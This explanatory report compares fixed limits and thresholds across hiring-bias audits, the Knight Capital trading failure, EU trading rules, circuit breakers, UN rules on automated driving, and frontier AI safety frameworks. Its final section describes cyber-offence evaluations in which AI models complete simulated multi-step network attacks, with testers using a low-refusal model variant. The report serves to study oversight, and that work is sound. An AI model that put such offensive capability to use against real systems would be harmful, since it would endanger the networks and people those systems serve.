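The department has more resources under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450 and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department lacked this expertise when it reviewed the 32 companies. Its $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September 2026 shows it is willing to pursue large companies, though that case concerned delivery workers' pay.

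On 1 October 2026, the department and two other city agencies declared that an organisation that breaks the law is still responsible if it relied on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

None of these measures changes the coverage test, so an employer still first decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The new staff could examine that decision if the department asked for hiring records from employers that have published nothing. For example, they could check whether recruiters ever called applicants with strong CVs and low scores.

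### Who pays the auditor

Under the city's rule, an auditor isn't independent if she helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either. She doesn't need the department's approval, and either the employer or the vendor can hire her. Her fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since that would rule out all paid auditors. The rule doesn't limit repeat business, so an auditor might earn half her income from one vendor and still claim to be independent. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law doesn't define independence clearly and leaves auditors, vendors and employers to decide what it means in practice.

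The companies also supply the data. They can limit it to one region or period, although the audit should explain why. If the auditor thinks there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, she can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. The rule doesn't tell her to check the data against the employer's hiring records, so a bias audit can rest entirely on evidence that the audited company selected.

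An employer that dislikes an audit's result may also be able to commission another. Suppose the first audit of a new tool gives a ratio of 0.74, and a second, with different test data, gives 0.83. Before using the tool, the employer has to publish only the most recent audit, so outsiders would never learn about the 0.74.

Letting companies pay for the audits has practical advantages. They have the data, and a contract gives the auditor access to it without a legal fight. If companies didn't pay, the city would have to fund audits of hundreds of tools. Companies already pay the accountants who audit their finances. A vendor's audit can also serve many small employers that couldn't afford their own. The calculation gives an auditor little room to favour the company, because any competent auditor who receives the figures for the 400 men and 300 women will get 0.60.

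But a fixed formula doesn't prevent a company from choosing favourable figures, and an auditor who questions them may lose the client. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both companies and their third-party auditors, but couldn't determine whether anything similar happens in New York. Audits of frontier AI developers raise the same concern when the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

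The city could let companies keep paying for audits but take away their choice of auditor. Employers and vendors would pay into a fund, and the department would assign auditors and recalculate a random sample of ratios from the original hiring records. This would take staff time, and an assigned auditor might know less about a particular tool than one the vendor chose.

A simpler change would be to require auditors to send every completed audit to a public repository. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository for published audits. Including unpublished ones would stop an employer from quietly discarding the audit with the 0.74 result. The requirement wouldn't affect employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, since they have no reason to hire an auditor.

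## Loss limits and halts in automated trading

A New York employer's bias audit can be almost a year old when an applicant reads it, but checks on automated trading have to work much faster, because a faulty program can do most of its damage before anyone identifies it. Trading firms use software to decide where and when to send orders to buy and sell shares. It can send thousands of orders too quickly for a person to approve each one, so the limits on the software have to be automatic too. Trading firms and exchanges have worked with such limits for much longer than employers or benefits offices have, and some of the failures are well documented.

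### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange and to those that let customers trade through them. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if:

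- it would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- its price or size is outside set limits
- it appears to duplicate another order

The SEC requires thresholds to be "appropriate" and controls to be "reasonably designed", but it leaves the numbers to each firm. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard that obliges each firm to write its own rule. That makes sense, because a $2 million position that is trivial for one firm could ruin another. An examiner may have to argue with the firm about whether its threshold is too high, but she can easily check whether the threshold works by having the firm send an oversized order through a test system and seeing if the system rejects it.

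The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen the limit on its own orders. The broker may hand some of the other controls to a customer that is a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. When a firm trades with its own money, the same company sets the limit and hopes to profit from the trades.

Each firm must review its controls at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification.

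### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the market access rule took effect, its software mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

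The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

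In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old Power Peg code. Reusing it would have been harmless if technicians had replaced the old code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

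When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

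Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, where the router's unwanted positions built up. The final positions added up to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. At their average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding it did not stop them.

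Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed the positions but not the limits, so staff had to remember the limits themselves. It sent no automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the growing positions were coming from.

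Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

On paper, Knight's $2 million limit was explicit in most respects. It set a number for a defined account, and the firm's own systems measured the position. An auditor who read Knight's documents could have recorded the limit as in place. She would have found the problem only by asking what the router would do when the account exceeded $2 million, or by testing it.

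Connecting that limit might not have been the best remedy, because the 33 Account also collected positions from ordinary mismatches. A hard stop at $2 million could have halted legitimate trading for a broker of Knight's size. The SEC faulted Knight mainly for having no firm-wide threshold that would automatically block orders. If Knight had set one at $200 million, the router, at its average pace, would have stopped after about 80 seconds with 3% of its final positions.

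Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much. It also had a warning in October 2011, when another system mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

The yearly review and certificate didn't help either. When Knight's compliance department first assessed the firm under the rule, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule requires certifying that the controls themselves comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still found the certificate defective. The correct wording would have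 made little difference, since he believed the controls complied and would presumably have signed that too.

Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The payment was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and the SEC's staff could object to the firm's choice. New York's hiring law doesn't let the city object to the auditor an employer chooses for its software.

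### Testing and kill functions in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the European Union's counterpart in much more detail. Several of its requirements match a failure at Knight closely:

| What went wrong at Knight | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| A technician missed a server and nobody checked | A designated person reviews each material change, and the firm records who made and approved it |
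| Power Peg kept repeating orders | The system switches itself off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on |
| Nobody acted on the warning emails | Alerts within five seconds, and a process for acting on them |
| The account limit wasn't connected to the router | Automatic blocking of orders that risk breaching the firm's own thresholds |
| Staff couldn't tell where the positions came from | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order |

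Knight might still have made the same mistakes under these rules, since it was already breaking a simpler one. But an inspector could have asked for more specific evidence, such as proof of who approved a change. A firm can provide that in a few minutes, while showing that its controls are reasonably designed could take months.

A firm must test its algorithms outside live trading before using them, and set limits in advance on the number, price and value of the orders they place. It must also check each year that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This capacity requirement adjusts to the firm's activity without letting the firm choose the number.

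The best-known requirement is the *kill function*, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that haven't yet led to a trade. This wouldn't have helped Knight much by itself, because its losses came from completed trades, and cancelling waiting orders doesn't stop a router from sending new ones. To address that, the regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Like the stop button in the AI Act, a kill function depends on someone deciding to use it, whereas the switch-off after repeated executions is automatic.

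Firms can override their own blocks, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. Without a procedure like this, a trader whose large but legitimate order keeps being blocked would have a reason to ask for a permanently higher limit.

Every year the firm must assess its own systems and compliance and write a validation report. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, has a template that takes firms through the regulation article by article. The firm's risk managers write the report, its internal auditors check it if it has any, and its senior management approves it. Because they all work for the firm, this is not an audit in the full sense, and it can easily turn into an inventory, as Knight's first assessment did.

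Trading is easier to check from outside because the firm doesn't hold the only record. Exchanges also record the orders they receive, and the regulation requires firms to reconcile their logs with information from exchanges and brokers. If a firm deleted part of its log to hide something, it would still have to explain why the exchange's record was different.

### Halting the whole market

Limits at one firm don't help when thousands of investors sell at once for good reasons. American exchanges deal with this through *circuit breakers*, which halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are:

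| Level | Fall | Index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day. If the index falls to 5,580, recovers after the halt and falls to 5,580 again, trading continues unless the index drops to 5,220.

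According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a computer system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the three thresholds. When the index crosses one, the system sends a message and the exchanges stop trading, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is serious enough.

The coronavirus pandemic set off Level 1 halts on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The first three came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second, before most of the companies in the index had begun trading. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time each day. The futures exchange CME, where people trade contracts on the future value of the index, was slower. Its staff learned of each halt from a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded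 in the meantime.

The thresholds have changed several times. The exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had lost 22.6% in a day, and set the first threshold at a fall of 250 points, then about 12%. They later raised it to 350 points, but the index had risen much faster. When the circuit breakers first halted trading, in October 1997, 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The limit was explicit, but it halted trading on a smaller fall than intended because it was set in points and not as a percentage of the index.

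In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with a first threshold of 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges then adopted the present levels. They needed the SEC's approval for each change and explained their reasons in public filings. Outsiders can therefore find out when and why a threshold changed, but they can't do this for the limit on Knight's 33 Account.

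### Whether a known threshold speeds up the fall

Everyone in the market knows what price level will trigger the next halt. Some economists suspect that this draws prices towards that level, an effect they call the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model it in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", and Vereckey describes their reasoning in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. During a halt, investors can't sell their shares or react to news. Those who dislike that risk sell before the halt, and the price has to fall to attract buyers. The fall brings the halt closer, which makes more investors want to sell, even though nobody is cheating or behaving unreasonably.

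The researchers tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment, so they didn't have to rely on the few days when it reached one. As the market neared a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely relative to rises, and trading increased. The size of the swings also rose more steeply the closer the market came. This is broadly what the model predicts, but it seems hard to rule out that bad news caused both the fall and the turbulence.

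A second model, in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also produces a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) provides some evidence from a small group of stocks that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of its halt threshold.

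The favourite example of critics of circuit breakers is China, which introduced one with a 5% threshold in January 2016. Trading halted on two of the first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished the breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. Chen thinks the threshold was too tight for a volatile market, so China's experience may be a poor guide to how a 7% threshold would work in a calmer one.

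The exchanges' working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell as far as 12.18% after the halt but didn't reach 13%. On the other three days with halts it kept falling after trading resumed, to lows between 8% and 10%, which the group took as a sign that the market was moving toward a price unrelated to the thresholds. The group drew no conclusion about 20%, because the index has never come close enough to it under the present rules.

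The days with halts are weak evidence either way. A market that keeps falling after a halt may still have reached the threshold sooner because investors feared the halt. Three of the four halts also followed bad overnight news and came so soon after the opening that there was little trading to examine. The group consisted of exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading firms, and was judging the exchanges' own rules.

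The WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, studied the question more directly, using detailed trading data from March 2020. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what would happen in a panic. In an early analysis, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy had the impression that prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, though it also cited the New York Stock Exchange's view that the market mostly settled near the 7% level afterwards. The disagreement probably won't end until there are more halts to study.

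Chen would like regulators to consider direct signs that a market has stopped working, not only how far prices have fallen. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020, and suspects the market would have been fine without the halts. But "disorderly trading" is a standard that someone would have to apply within seconds, while investors guessed at the decision. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes, as a compromise, halting trading when price swings reach a set size. A computer could still apply this rule, and in the model it reduces the magnet effect.

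### Harms that take longer to measure

A trading firm can calculate its position almost instantly and add up its risks in dollars. Most harms from automated decisions take far longer to appear, and there is no running total of them to compare with a threshold. A benefits office, for example, may learn that it wrongly refused someone only when she wins an appeal months later.

An office could use a faster proxy, such as the share of applications its software refuses. Suppose the software normally refuses 30%, and a rule halts it when it has refused more than 90 of the last 200 applicants. If a bad update made it refuse everyone, the halt would come after about 45 applications. This would be an easy way to limit a Knight-style accident. It would not catch software that had wrongly refused the same kind of applicant since launch, because the refusal rate would never jump. Colorado's unlawful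 limits on Medicaid for cancer patients were closer to that kind of error.

Checks made before each action transfer better to AI, and developers have begun to put similar ones around AI agents. They suit conditions that software can check from the action alone, such as the size of a payment, but software can't tell from a refusal alone whether it is fair.

Stopping is also unusually easy in trading. If a broker's router shuts down, its customers can often trade elsewhere, and a 15-minute halt does most investors little harm. An automated car can't safely switch itself off on a motorway, so rules for automated driving provide for a handover to the driver. When benefits software stops, people can go without rent money, so an office that wants an automatic halt also needs enough caseworkers to take over the files.

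## Handover rules for automated lane keeping

When an automated car meets a problem it can't handle, something has to control the car until the driver takes over or the car stops. A limit on automated driving has to cover that whole period. UN Regulation No. 157 does this for *automated lane keeping systems*, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver stays available. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations. Under the treaty behind it, a national authority approves a car model, and the other parties that apply the regulation accept that approval. Fifty-nine parties were applying the regulation by mid-2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running record of amendments.

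### Where the car may drive itself

Under United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if:

- she is in her seat, belted and available to take over
- pedestrians and cyclists may not use the road, and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic
- the system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects its safe operation
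- its data recorder is working
- the weather and the road "allow the operation"

As soon as one of these conditions stops holding, the car must normally ask the driver to take over. The last condition is the vaguest, but the maker must declare in advance the types of situation in which the car will hand over, so the approval authority has something to test.

The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h, so it was mainly useful in traffic jams. Amendments adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed the car to change lanes. A car may go faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. At 130 km/h, its sensors must also reliably detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, compared with 46 metres at 60 km/h. If fog shortens that range, the car has to slow down. A further amendment in 2025 restricted ordinary lane changes to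 roads where the system can cope with the speed of vehicles approaching from behind.

### From the first warning to a standstill

The regulation calls the request to the driver a *transition demand*. The table shows what happens after one at 130 km/h, assuming that the driver doesn't respond and the car holds its speed until it starts slowing to a stop.

| Time | What the car does | Distance covered |
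|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and shuts off any film or game on its screens | 0 m |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | May begin to stop | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | Stands still, if it brakes at 4 m/s² throughout | 524 m |

The car must keep driving for at least those ten seconds. During that time it may slow down, but it may stop only if the traffic requires it. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it can begin to stop immediately.

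For an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. By the table's figures, that is more than half a kilometre before the exit. For anything unexpected, such as roadworks, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. At 130 km/h, a car that first detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead will reach it in about four seconds, long before the ten seconds are up. Because the driver may not take over in time in an emergency, the regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

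The driver can take over with the system's off switch or by steering, braking or accelerating with her hands on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also ends the handover, but only after the car confirms that she is attentive, for example by checking that she is looking at the road or the mirrors.

If nobody takes over, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, for a car that can't change lanes, the lane it is in. The system then switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until she restarts the engine.

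### When a driver counts as available

If the driver leaves her seat for more than one second or undoes her belt, the car must prompt her to take over. It must also detect at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds to treat her as available. The regulation's examples include blinking, conscious head or body movements, and use of the driver's controls. Without two such signs, the car must warn her immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the handover begins.

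Suppose the driver faints just after giving both signs. The car might not detect this for 30 seconds, would then warn her for 15, and would wait another 10 before beginning to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The manufacturer can choose a faster system, and must justify its choice of signs to the authority with documented evidence.

Being available is much less demanding than being attentive. A driver watching a film blinks and moves her head, so she could pass the test without having looked at the road for 20 minutes. The regulation allows this because the car is driving. It requires less of her than the EU's AI Act requires of people who oversee hiring software, since she doesn't have to notice the system's mistakes. But she does have to resume driving when she hasn't been following the road.

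In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) prompted 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Their responses were slower and more varied when they had been reading a newspaper, and some took longer than ten seconds. An average would hide these slower drivers, but the rule has to account for them. Drivers can also take the wheel faster than they can work out what the surrounding cars are doing, so they can meet the regulation's test of attentiveness before they are ready to change lanes.

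If the driver is slow to take over, the car is still under control, because she can take over while it is stopping. The danger then comes from the stop, since other drivers may not expect a stationary car on a motorway. This is a good reason to require faster cars to be able to change lanes before they stop.

### The cut-in formula

The car must also avoid some collisions that another driver causes. In a *cut-in*, a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The *time to collision* is the gap between the two vehicles divided by their relative speed, *v*, in metres per second. The automated car must avoid the collision if:

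time to collision > *v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at 20. The relative speed is 10 metres per second, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car enters 13 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds and the automated car has to avoid the collision. If it enters 11 metres ahead, the time is 1.1 seconds, and the automated car doesn't have to avoid the collision under this formula.

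The 6 is the braking rate in m/s². In the example, the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the 0.35 seconds before braking takes effect, then by 8.3 metres (10² ÷ 12) while the car brakes to the other car's speed, for a total of 11.8 metres.

A reaction time of 0.35 seconds would be very fast for a person, but the car has had some warning. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement, which takes place when its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The two times add up to 1.07 seconds. One of the regulation's own models of a competent and careful driver allows 1.15 seconds, made up of 0.4 to recognise the risk and 0.75 to start braking. The formula therefore seems to require roughly human speed, although the regulation doesn't explain the 0.35 seconds where it sets out the formula.

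The rule also assumes that the other vehicle keeps a steady speed. The formula doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes for a queue, however dangerous that is. In such cases, the car must still do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, and must not simply switch off.

An annex gives two models of such a driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. In the first, the driver brakes after the 1.15-second delay, at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), or up to 0.85 g (about 8.3 m/s²) once the vehicle cutting in is fully in front. In the second, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at no more than 6 m/s². Because the first driver brakes harder and the second can start earlier, the models may give different results on whether a driver could have prevented a particular crash.

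Critics have concentrated on how much the choice of test settings matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) studied how testers turn the regulation's scenarios into specific speeds and distances, and found that the effect of those settings depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criteria for judging the result. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that the regulation "leaves room for interpretation" and that the technical service, which tests cars for the authority, selects the specific test parameters. This criticism applies less to the cut-in formula. An independent tester who measures a gap of 15 metres at a relative speed of 10 metres per second knows that the car should have avoided the crash, provided the rule's other conditions held.

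### What the recorder keeps

Every car with the system must have a recorder that shows whether the driver or the system was in control at any time, and the system can't start unless the recorder works. The recorder logs each time the system switches on or off, each request to the driver, and each emergency manoeuvre, detected collision, severe failure and minimum risk manoeuvre. Each entry has a date, a time and, where one applies, a reason, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version. These requirements are far more specific than the AI Act's general duty to log events.

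The log can show whether the car had asked the driver to take over before a crash, but it is less useful for checking the handover itself. It doesn't have to record the escalation at four seconds or where the driver was looking. Each timestamp only has to be accurate to within a second, so a recorded wait of ten seconds could have lasted anywhere from eight to twelve seconds.

The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. National and regional law determines who gets access. The regulation doesn't itself entitle drivers to see the record, though they may need it to prove that the car was driving. The recorder may overwrite its oldest entries when full. According to a note to the 2023 text, the UN working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, which it equated with about six months of use.

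### Auditing the maker

Track tests cover only a small part of what can happen on a road, so the approval authority also audits how the maker manages safety. The maker must show that it has working procedures for design, testing, production and use, and that independent staff within the company audit them. It must also monitor crashes involving the system and report critical incidents to the authority.

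The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the maker's safety argument by choosing particular hazards and tracing how the design handles them. It also simulates a fault in at least one component to see how the car reacts. This counts as an audit because the maker doesn't choose all the evidence. But under the regulation, the authority is not to test several component failures at once, although accidents can come from a combination of faults, as happened at Knight Capital.

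The maker's detailed hazard analysis is confidential, but the authority can inspect it, for instance at the maker's offices. The maker must keep the analysis for ten years after it stops producing the model. If later cars don't match the approved design, the authority can withdraw the approval.

Other countries depend heavily on the authority that granted the approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a July proposal by carmakers and parts suppliers that would require the authority to consult its counterparts at least 30 days before approving a system for use in their countries. The UN working party approved an amended version.

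### From fixed numbers to a safety case

Regulation 157 covers one task on one kind of road. A driverless taxi in a city also has to deal with cyclists, junctions and children who run into the street, and nobody could write a formula for each of these, as the regulation does for cut-ins. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

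The rules consist of a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a *global technical regulation* that also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. The UN regulation isn't yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) still lists it as a draft, "Regulation No. [185]", although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months from the notice to block it, so it could count as adopted under the treaty in late January 2027 at the earliest.

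Under the new rules, the maker must present a *safety case*, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A maker might claim that its car copes with cyclists at junctions, explain why its sensors and software make this likely, and support it with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. The authority then judges whether the argument holds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring cars in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

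The change is one of degree, because Regulation 157 already requires a documented safety argument and an audit alongside its numerical requirements. Supporters value the flexibility. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA praises the new rules for prescribing outcomes without favouring any technology, though it represents parts suppliers and its experts helped to draft the rules. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects common rules to prevent a patchwork of national ones. A safety case can also cover dangers the regulators didn't think of, and it gives makers less reason to tune a car to a few known tests.

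The main drawback is that outsiders lose a clear test. If a car approved under Regulation 157 hits a vehicle that cut in with 1.5 seconds to spare at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, a researcher with good measurements can show that it broke the rule. Under a safety case, the maker could reply that the car is still safer overall than a careful driver, and the researcher would need the maker's data to answer. "Competent" is also a standard in Kaplow's sense, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence. Motoring organisations have been cautious too. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from their federation, the FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

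A safety case could still include a few fixed minimums, such as the cut-in formula for motorways. National rules and UN guidance may also restore some of the detail. China's representative told the drafters that its national regulation would build on the global text with more detailed provisions. The UN working party is preparing guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that this guidance was still a draft when the forum voted.

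## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a self-driving car. Many of these developers have published the conditions they intend to apply. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the leading developers promised to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They publish these thresholds in documents called *safety frameworks*.

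A framework consists largely of *if-then commitments*. If tests show that a model has a named dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before going further. The threshold concerns what a model could do, because waiting for evidence of harm would be reckless if the harm is an epidemic. Setting the threshold early also commits the company before it has a finished, expensive model it wants to sell.

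### One threshold from wording to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' abilities to make biological and chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and speed up AI research. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

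OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how the High threshold for cybersecurity works. A model meets the threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, including by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the ability being tested. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts.

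The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group considers the scores but makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as assessments by outside experts. It then reviews a second report on how well the safeguards work and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards, started a programme that gives trusted users wider access, and published the test results.

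Anterola and colleagues call this a functioning commitment, with a condition fixed in advance and a result that clearly crosses it. That seems a little generous. The published threshold includes neither the 32-step network nor the number of completed attacks that would count. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, although the model completed none of its ten attempts. Outsiders can read the threshold, the scores and the decision, but without a pass mark they can't derive the decision from the scores.

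### Three companies' cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's cyber thresholds with those of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models:

| | When stronger safeguards apply | What an assessor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | What the model can do |
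| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm the model would add |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

They used OpenAI's version from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from February 2026. For Anthropic's other thresholds, they used a later version, which it had issued by April 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document about its legal duties, has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

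An earlier version of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold for later, and the February 2026 version dropped the category without setting one. Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, three times as often as GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues judge that the model met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's own policy did not require the company to respond. Anthropic continued to test for cyber abilities and could still take precautions voluntarily, but it had no published limit that outsiders could hold it to.

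### Calculating expected harm

To put these thresholds on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues calculate how much harm a model would add in a year. For each kind of attack, or *pathway*:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this once with AI and once without, subtract, and add up the differences across all the pathways.

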